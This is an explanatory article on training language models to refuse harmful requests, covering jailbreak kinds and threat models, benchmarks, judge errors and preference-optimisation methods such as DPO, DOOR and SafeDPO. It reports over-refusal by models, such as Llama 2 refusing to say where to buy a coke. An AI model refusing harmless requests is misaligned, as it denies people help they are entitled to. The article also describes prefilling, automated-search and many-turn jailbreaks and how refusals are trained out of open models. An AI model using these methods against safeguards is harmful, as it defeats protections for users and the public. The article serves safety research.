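# Training language models to refuse harmful requests: preference optimisation, adversarial training and unlearning

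## What safety training is for and how it is tested

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Safety training is any change developers make to those weights to stop the model from helping with harmful requests, such as those for malware, weapon designs or harassment. The most visible result is a refusal, an answer that declines the harmful part of a request. Developers use three main families of methods. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Adversarial training trains it on attacks found by searching for inputs that defeat that model or a similar one. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or at least no longer shows, some chosen knowledge.

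### From raw text to assistant

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts each next piece of text a little better. The resulting model continues documents, and it has learned whatever helps with prediction, including a good deal about poisons, fraud and breaking into computers. The training objective does not distinguish a page on treating a poisoning from a page on carrying one out, so if a harmful passage is the likely continuation of a prompt, the model has been trained to produce it.

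Developers turn this raw model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard method to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022.

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers written by people.
2. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings.
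3. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from drifting far from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this step started.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers usually repeat the training steps, revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models as they go. Some also add a stage called mid-training, which keeps the prediction objective of pretraining but comes before the model learns to follow instructions. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves safety data into that stage, though it describes most safety work as still happening afterwards. Commercial developers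 publish little about this process, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released every stage of its model family, along with the training data.

Training a model to follow instructions does not teach it to refuse harmful requests. If anything, it makes harmful help easier to get, because a user can simply ask instead of coaxing the model into continuing the right sort of document. OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully to unsafe prompts, and trained later versions to refuse them. Developers still make such models on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which the company used in some of its tests of what the model could do if misused.

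Preference optimisation either belongs to the ranking and reinforcement steps or replaces them with training directly on the ranked pairs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, ranks safe answers above unsafe ones for harmful prompts, and helpful answers above needless refusals for harmless prompts. Adversarial training usually happens during post-training too, but the prompts come from a human or automated attacker searching for inputs that still produce harmful answers. Unlearning generally comes last. The developer further trains a model that has already learned the unwanted material, trying to damage that knowledge and leave the rest intact.

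### What an attacker has to work with

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a safety-trained model give help that it was trained to withhold. How hard this is depends first on the attacker's access to the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) assumes an attacker with only a chat window, who can send any text, read the answers and try again, but can't see the weights or the developer's standing instructions. Some services also let customers write the opening words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Some companies sell fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them, so the customer can change the weights without receiving them.

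Anyone can download an open-weight model, calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the chance of a harmful answer, and train the refusals away. Dolphin is a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B that was retrained to remove its refusals. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) used it in their experiments for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because it often gave detailed answers to forbidden questions. Open weights can also endanger closed models, since an attacker may search for a jailbreak on a downloaded model and then try it on a closed one.

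Jailbreaks come in four broad kinds. A static disguise wraps the request in a fixed form, such as a role-play, a fictional setting or an encoding. Persuasion gives the model an argument or a false pretext for helping. In automated search, a program, often another language model, rewrites the prompt until a version works. A many-turn conversation approaches the harmful request through a series of milder ones. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to the model's answers or designs it against a known defence.

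### Two error rates

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for one harmful behaviour *y*, one attack *g* and one target model *f*. The attack produces *N* prompts, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*),

where *c* is a judge that returns 1 if the model's answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The denominator here is the number of attempts. Other studies divide by the number of harmful requests and count a request as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. The difference can be enormous. Suppose an attacker tries ten prompts for each of twenty requests and gets one harmful answer per request. The attack success rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests, and an attacker who needs only one working answer will care about the 100%.

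Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and most did poorly. But when they took the best jailbreak for each question, the average harmfulness score was between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) similarly reports how safe a model is against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt.

Over-refusal is the opposite error. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as declining a request when a safe and plausible answer exists. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

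Neither rate means much on its own. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions to several models and labelled every answer by hand. The questions contain no jailbreak, so the middle column below shows the success rate of the simplest attack, which is to ask directly. The first two rows are hypothetical models added for comparison, and the other three are real models that are now outdated.

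| Model | Unsafe questions answered in full (of 200) | Safe questions refused, wholly or partly (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 (0%) | 250 (100%) |
| Answers everything | 200 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 0 (0%) | 149 (59.6%) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 128 (64%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| GPT-4 | 1 (0.5%) | 21 (8.4%) |

A program that prints "no" to every question ties with Llama 2 and beats GPT-4 on the middle column. The best real model on the right-hand column is the one that answered most of the unsafe questions. Llama 2's refusals were sometimes absurd. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it declined to help with obtaining illegal drugs. Röttger and colleagues think that such models responded to alarming words rather than to the meaning of the whole question. The system prompt, the standing instructions that Meta supplied with the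 model, caused part of the problem, but Llama 2 still refused 74 of the safe questions wholly or partly without it.

A high refusal rate is not evidence that a model is safe, although a given training method may still trade over-refusal against safety. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues measured it by refusals, so a model that refuses readily scores high on both of their rates. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a failure only when the model produced unsafe content, so a harmless answer to a toxic prompt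 counted as safe. On that measure, one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, kept both errors below 1%, while another, Airavata-7B, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of toxic ones.

The same problem occurs in frontier models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions on protein design, at three levels of biological risk, and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 best separated the risky questions from the benign ones, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. They measured separation with Youden's *J*, which amounts to the refusal rate on risky questions minus the refusal rate on benign ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

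### Building the tests

To decide which requests count as harmful, Mazeika and colleagues started from the usage policies of four AI companies. For their benchmark, HarmBench, they wrote 510 behaviours that a publicly available model should not exhibit, 110 of them involving images. They tried to leave out requests that many people make for good reasons. They also wanted requests where a model could provide something a search engine could not, so they gave 100 of the behaviours a passage of specific context. To check this, one researcher took 20 behaviours from each of several collections and searched the web for ten minutes per behaviour. The searches succeeded for half of the behaviours from AdvBench, an older and widely used set, and for none of HarmBench's contextual ones. Developers may tune their defences on 100 of the 510 behaviours but must keep the other 410 for the final test.

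StrongREJECT, the test set of Souly and colleagues, is smaller and stricter about wording. It criticises older sets for being repetitive (24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions) or vague, and for sometimes asking for things that models are right to answer. Its 313 questions cover six categories of harm, and major models refused all of them when asked directly. A person with internet access could write up the answer to any of them within an hour, so responses are easy to grade and the questions are safe to publish. For the same reason, the test can show whether a model will provide forbidden material but not whether it would give an expert's help with something truly hard to find.

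Tests of over-refusal need harmless questions that look harmful, because ordinary prompts rarely trigger a refusal. XSTest has 250 safe questions written by people, in ten types such as innocent double meanings ("kill a Python process") and violence in video games. Its 200 unsafe questions are slightly edited versions of these. By 2024 the set had become too easy, and Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of the safe questions properly. Cui and colleagues automated the process to build OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful prompts and rewrite each into five that only sound harmful, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. They estimate that a little under 2% of the prompts may still be harmful, so a model would be right to refuse those.

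Most comparisons use OR-Bench's hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three leading models, along with 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything. Because the hard prompts were chosen for having been refused, a 30% refusal rate on them does not mean that a model refuses 30% of ordinary users' requests.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Studies now produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so the judge *c* in the formula is nearly always a program. Early studies searched each answer for stock phrases of refusal and counted a success if they found none. This method counts an answer as harmful help even if it opens with cheerful agreement and then rambles, repeats the question or stops. Souly and colleagues re-examined a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, which other researchers had obtained just by translating requests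 into Scots Gaelic. The full answers Souly and colleagues got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

To see how far judges err, they paid five people to rate answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken) and compared the 1,361 resulting labels with the scores of nine automated judges. Phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.484 on average, almost half the scale. HarmBench's judge, a language model fine-tuned for the purpose, was off by only 0.013, and the StrongREJECT judge by 0.012. The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that follows a rubric:

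score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The "refused" mark is either 0 or 1, while the marks for how specific and convincing the response is range from 0 to 1. A response that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing scores zero.

Souly and colleagues suspected that empty answers are so common because jailbreaks make models worse at answering. They tested this on Dolphin, which already answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any fall in its score must come from poorer answers. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models also tended to lower Dolphin's scores. The researchers found the same pattern when they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o.

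Benchmarks differ on what should count as a successful attack. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task even if, say, the code does not work, because it aims to measure the safety training separately from the model's competence. StrongREJECT measures how much the attacker gained. A weak model that tries and fails will therefore look unsafe on HarmBench and fairly harmless on StrongREJECT. HarmBench also found that when success was judged by phrase matching, the success rate could change by up to 30% depending on how much text the model was allowed to write.

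Even better judges still count some failed attacks as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. The best, JADES, splits the harmful question into parts and scores the answer on each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. On a set of 330 answers without outright refusals, people had labelled about a third of the answers it judged successful as failures.

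Errors of this kind can produce a false finding. Niloy and Rahaman tested 250 attack prompts on each model and scored the responses by phrase matching, which counted 16.8% of the attacks as successful against Llama 3 8B and 40.8% against its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. This made Meta's newer model look far less safe. However, the program recognised refusals only when they contained straight apostrophes, and it counted at least 49 of the newer model's refusals as successful attacks because they used curly ones. Under a judge that assessed the content of the responses, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. These figures are also provisional, because the researchers have not yet validated the judge against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

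## Learning to refuse from ranked answers

Much of the data used to train models to refuse harmful requests consists of ranked pairs of answers, known as preference pairs. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is normally a refusal and the worse one provides the help. Developers use pairs partly because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. The older training method uses the pairs to train a reward model, which is then used in reinforcement learning. Developers can instead train the assistant directly on the pairs, but this method is derived mathematically from the older one and rests on the same assumptions.

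### From rankings to a reward

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the winner of a comparison. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of a person preferring answer *y*⁺ to answer *y*⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*y*⁺ beats *y*⁻) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).

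The function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the first is preferred. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer's score is 1 higher, and 95% when it is 3 higher.

Nobody can observe these scores, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. This is often a copy of the assistant with an extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Training minimises

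−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)),

averaged over all the pairs. This loss is large when the reward model scores the worse answer higher, and close to zero when it puts the better answer far ahead.

The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the assistant gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) the same probability for the reference model. The aim is to maximise

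average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over the answers that the assistant itself writes. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the assistant favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets the price of drifting. Without this penalty, the assistant could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, or settle on a few high-scoring answers.

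### Dropping the reward model

Reinforcement learning of this kind takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, and the assistant has to keep writing new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can pursue the same objective without reinforcement learning. They derived the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) as follows.

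1. For any reward *r*, the objective has an exact best solution, πᵣ(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*). The best model takes each of the reference model's probabilities and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Calculating *Z*(*x*) is impractical, because there are far too many possible answers. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model: *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(πᵣ(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).
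3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers, so it cancels.
4. The developer can therefore put the assistant π in the place of πᵣ and adjust its weights until it predicts the rankings as well as possible.

The loss for one pair is

*L* = −log σ( β log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − β log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ).

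The first logarithm measures how much more or less likely the better answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the worse answer. Each logarithm, multiplied by β, acts as a reward, which is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Each training step combines an update that raises the log-probability of the better answer with one that lowers that of the worse answer. Together they widen the gap between the answers, but because both change the same parameters, the better answer can still become less likely. A factor, σ(reward of *y*⁻ − reward of *y*⁺), scales the step. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the better answer's reward rises above the worse one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor. With it, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning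 on models with up to 6 billion parameters, though their tests covered sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, not refusing harmful requests.

### How refusals can disappear while the loss falls

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. If β = 0.1 and training on a harmful prompt lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and that of the harmful answer by 12, the gap shifts by 10 in the refusal's favour. Multiplied by β, that is a shift of 1, so the loss falls even though the refusal has become less likely.

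| | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal's log-probability relative to the reference model | 0 | −2 |
| Harmful answer's log-probability relative to the reference model | 0 | −12 |
| β × gap between them | 0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Loss | −log σ(0) = 0.693 | −log σ(1) = 0.313 |
| Refusal's probability as a multiple of its starting value | 1 | *e*⁻² ≈ 0.14 |

The training loss has fallen a great deal, but the model is now only about 0.14 times as likely as before to give the refusal it was supposed to learn. The loss would also be 0.313 if the refusal's log-probability had risen by 2 and the harmful answer's had fallen by 8, so the formula does not favour that much better outcome.

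The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so any probability these two answers lose goes to others. Those can be refusals in different words, which do no harm, but they can also be harmful answers in different words. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the preferred answers falls during training, even as the loss falls. They call the displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to answers much worse than the preferred one, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

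They first produced it in a very simple setting, with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This happens because a model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and a DPO step favours words whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the other's. "No" and "Never" have much in common, so the subtraction can cancel most of what makes "No" a negative word, and what remains may point towards something quite different.

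For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measured similarity with a score they call CHES:

CHES = *h*⁺ · *h*⁻ − ‖*h*⁺‖²,

where *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the sums of the model's final activations over the words of the better and worse answers. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. On a general preference dataset, the pairs with the highest scores caused the largest falls in the preferred answers' probability, while those with the lowest scores made the preferred answers more likely. Counting how many characters differed between the two answers did not predict the effect.

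Safety training can easily produce such similar pairs. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, had each model write two answers to every prompt, and marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so another model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out test prompts. Training for helpfulness cannot explain the drop, because this training aimed only to make the models refuse.

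When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a length-corrected version of CHES, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. DPO caused no displacement on a set of human-labelled answers from a variety of models. DPO can therefore teach refusals if the two answers in each pair differ enough, but training a cautious model on rankings of its own answers may make it less safe.

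Researchers are still working on displacement, which *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls a critical issue. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the worse answer once that answer is very unlikely, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of drift. The supervised term may often be enough. Training that included one showed little displacement in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), but the paper had no run without it for comparison. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for testing so many.

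### Training the refusal separately

Displacement concerns which responses gain probability. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked why DPO does so little to raise the probability of the refusal, and found two weaknesses in the gradient.

The weight on each training step shrinks too soon. In the worked example it has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, and it would fall below 0.01 if the gap between the answers grew from 10 to 50. Training can widen this gap just by making the harmful answer very unlikely, and after that it barely raises the probability of the refusal. That may be acceptable when both answers are decent and one is slightly better, but a developer wants a model to refuse a harmful request nearly every time.

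The other weakness is that the loss has no term for answers outside the pair. A training step that separates the two answers may also make a third more likely, and attackers can keep rewording their requests to find it. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO-trained models assigned lower probability to the words of the safe answers than the original model did, at least after a harmful opening.

Their remedy, which they call DOOR, replaces the comparison with two separate goals:

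*L* = −log π(*y*⁺ | *x*, opening of *y*⁻) − (2/β) log σ(−β log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))).

The first term is ordinary supervised training on refusals, except that the model is given the opening words of a harmful answer before the refusal. This teaches it to stop partway through a harmful answer, whereas ordinary refusals depend heavily on the first few words. The training signal for refusing no longer weakens as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The second term is an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. Zhao and colleagues add training on harmless prompts to preserve the model's other abilities. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that matter most for turning back to a refusal, such as "cannot".

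The methods were tested on Llama-3-8B with four kinds of attack. The figures are the percentages of attacks that produced a harmful answer. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. GCG and AutoDAN are automated searches for prompts that elicit harmful answers.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Many-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
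| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| Supervised refusals after harmful openings | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 |

DOOR beats DPO in every column, which supports the gradient analysis. But supervised training on refusals after harmful openings accounts for most of the gain against prefilling, the attack it most closely imitates. The unlearning term helps more against the automated searches. Multi-turn attacks still succeed almost half the time, perhaps because the training data contained no long conversations. Representation rerouting, an earlier method that changes a model's activations instead of training it on refusals, does much better against every attack except prefilling.

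After W-DOOR training, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 57.7% to 57.3%. Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal rate for harmless XSTest questions rose from 40.9% to 44.0%, compared with 45.6% after DPO. The starting rate is surprisingly high for a Llama 3 model, so the differences between the refusal rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

### Keeping helpfulness and harm apart

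People who give answers a single ranking have to weigh helpfulness against safety. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so different people will rank them differently. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately. The workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

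The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harm rankings. The cost model also learned from labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, so its scores have a meaningful zero: harmful answers should score above it and harmless ones below. Ideally, the assistant would maximise reward while never giving an answer with a positive cost. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer, Dai and colleagues put the limit on the average instead:

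maximise *J*ᴿ subject to *J*ᶜ ≤ 0,

where *J*ᴿ is the average reward and *J*ᶜ is the average cost plus a constant that sets how strict the limit is. They turned this into a single problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable price on harm. The assistant trains to maximise *J*ᴿ − λ*J*ᶜ. Whenever the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once the model is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The researchers also tried seven fixed prices, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well.

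They applied this method to Alpaca-7B, an early open model with little safety training, for three rounds, and wrote new attack prompts before the second and third. The crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These results date from 2023 and cover only single questions, but they show that a model can become both safer and more helpful when it starts out poor at both.

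A limit on the average still has an obvious gap, since many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the original rule that no answer may be unsafe. They treat the reward of every unsafe answer as minus infinity. The best model then gives unsafe answers a probability of zero, and the developer can get the right training pairs by editing the existing ones:

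- if the more helpful answer is safe, keep the pair as it is;
- if the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them;
- if both are unsafe, discard the pair.

Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs needs no reward model or cost model. Kim and colleagues also subtract a margin Δ inside σ when a pair has one safe answer and one unsafe answer. In the worked example, Δ = 2 would raise the loss from 0.313 to 1.313 and the weight on the next step from 0.27 to 0.73, so training would keep separating the answers for longer. They prove that the margin doesn't change the ideal solution, but setting it very high (Δ = 50) made the trained model less helpful.

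Kim and colleagues trained and tested SafeDPO on a dataset from the Safe RLHF project, with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. The project's cost model judged about 97% of SafeDPO's answers harmless, and GPT-4 judged all of them harmless. Five people also rated answers to 100 of the test questions. They gave SafeDPO 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 0.932 and 0.497. The model both started from scored 0.43 for safety but 0.868 for helpfulness. GPT-4, by contrast, had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours safe answers even when asked only about helpfulness.

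The results on XSTest make the cost clearer. Here SafeDPO is compared with Safe RLHF and two simpler ways of using DPO:

| Method | Harmless answers to unsafe questions (of 200) | Safe questions refused, wholly or partly (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness rankings | 29 (14.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| DPO without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 53 (26.5%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Safe RLHF | 169 (84.5%) | 8 (3.2%) |
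| SafeDPO | 200 (100%) | 31 (12.4%) |

Removing the bad pairs has little effect, whereas swapping the answers in each pair trains the model against the unsafe one. SafeDPO achieved its perfect score while refusing almost four times as many safe questions as Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strict rule, which doesn't allow borderline answers that might be unsafe. Their proof describes the ideal solution, which a real model trained on limited data may not reach. SafeDPO also keeps pairs in which both answers are refusals, and Razin and colleagues found that such pairs can make a model less safe.

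Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, try to balance something else: how strongly the model learns from each of the two answers in a pair. For each answer they estimate its mutual information with the prompt, roughly how much knowing the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the words of the answer. They take a high value to mean that the model already understands the answer well and may overfit to it. Their method, B-DPO, multiplies the two log-ratios in DPO's loss by

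λ⁺ = 2*I*(*y*⁻)ᵅ / (*I*(*y*⁺)ᵅ + *I*(*y*⁻)ᵅ) and λ⁻ = 2*I*(*y*⁺)ᵅ / (*I*(*y*⁺)ᵅ + *I*(*y*⁻)ᵅ),

where *I* is the mutual information and α = 1.5. If the refusal has twice the mutual information of the harmful answer, its weight is 0.52 and the harmful answer's is 1.48. A further factor keeps the overall size of the training steps close to that of ordinary DPO.

Without jailbreaks, Qwen2-7B answered StrongREJECT's questions safely 80.51% of the time before training, 84.03% after DPO and 92.01% after B-DPO. Adding only the weights to DPO raised the score to 85.30%, and adding only the scaling factor raised it to 86.58%, so the full gain depends on combining them. B-DPO also had the highest StrongREJECT score on the other two models tested, although its lead over DPO was small on Mistral-7B (73.48% to 70.29%). Scores on mathematics and other general tests changed little. However, the researchers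 used StrongREJECT to compare values of α, which may overstate the main result, and they used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so they didn't measure over-refusal.

B-DPO is also hard to reconcile with the diagnosis behind DOOR. The B-DPO researchers found that on unsafe prompts, models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe answer than with the harmful one. B-DPO therefore tends to weaken the pull towards refusals and strengthen the push away from harmful answers, while DOOR keeps the pull towards refusals constant. Both beat plain DPO in their own tests, but the B-DPO experiments did not include DOOR, so it is hard to tell which account of DPO's weakness is right.

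### Near-perfect safety scores

In an older experiment, reported in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) applied preference training to Falcon 11B, an open model released in 2024, using 47,077 pairs of safer and less safe answers. They compared DPO with ten related losses. They measured safety as the share of test prompts that drew a safe answer, according to the classifier Llama Guard 3, across about 14,000 plain harmful prompts and 31,000 that contained attacks. This combined score rose from 57.64% to 99.90% at best.

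Alami and colleagues report that the safety gains came with a loss of general ability, especially in mathematics. The evidence for the loss in mathematics is weak, because Falcon scored only 0.012 out of 1 on the MATH benchmark before training. After training with nine of the ten methods they tested, it scored between 0 and 0.0075, and with the other, Safe-NCA, it scored 0.015. The evidence of damage to instruction following is stronger. One of the safest versions fell from 0.387 to 0.274, though most of the others changed much less.

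Their conclusion that preference training can be enough for a safe and robust model is too strong. None of their tests measured over-refusal, so a model that refused everything could have scored 100%. The tests also used a fixed set of attack prompts, which were not revised in response to the trained model's answers. In the DOOR experiments, multi-turn attacks that built on the conversation succeeded about half the time against models that resisted other attacks well.

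Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, measured both kinds of error across eight open model families. They started from pretrained models, so that earlier safety training would not affect the results, and taught them to follow instructions before training them on preference pairs. DPO and SafeDPO produced the fewest unsafe answers to harmful prompts, but they also made the models refuse more harmless requests and write worse answers overall. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, caused little over-refusal but made the models only slightly safer. In Gemma 2, which they examined more closely, both DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred answers markedly less likely, so the displacement that Razin and colleagues described also occurs with SafeDPO, a method designed for safety.

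Choosing a different β did not reliably fix this. A higher β should keep the model closer to the reference model, but in Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests on Llama 3.1 it did not do so predictably for DPO or SafeDPO. At β = 0.01, DPO's answers became so poor that the attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. Their own method, Suan, adds a separate penalty for each answer that drifts from the reference model in either direction. In the worked example, it would penalise the refusal's fall of 2 as well as the harmful answer's fall of 12, even though the harmful answer fell further, as intended. Suan came close to DPO's safety with less over-refusal and better answers. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because the researchers tuned its settings but ran the other methods with their published defaults.

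## Training models to reason from a written policy

Human raters who choose the better answer in a preference pair without precise instructions fall back on their own habits, and the model learns those too. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI had people rank answers about self-harm, some preferred answers with an American suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. A change of policy can also make old rankings useless. Developers have therefore given much of this ranking to language models that apply written rules, and some now teach the rules to the assistant itself.

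### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and wrote 16 short principles for it, which they called a constitution. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

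1. The helpful model answered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them and a language model the rest.
2. The model criticised each answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and then rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model judged which of them better fitted a principle.
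5. These judgements and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness trained a reward model, which the researchers used in reinforcement learning.

In step 4 the researchers recorded which answer the judge chose and how confident it was, so a narrow preference counted for less than a clear one. This worked much better than recording only the choice. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers had to limit them to between 40% and 60% to keep the trained model from giving extreme answers.

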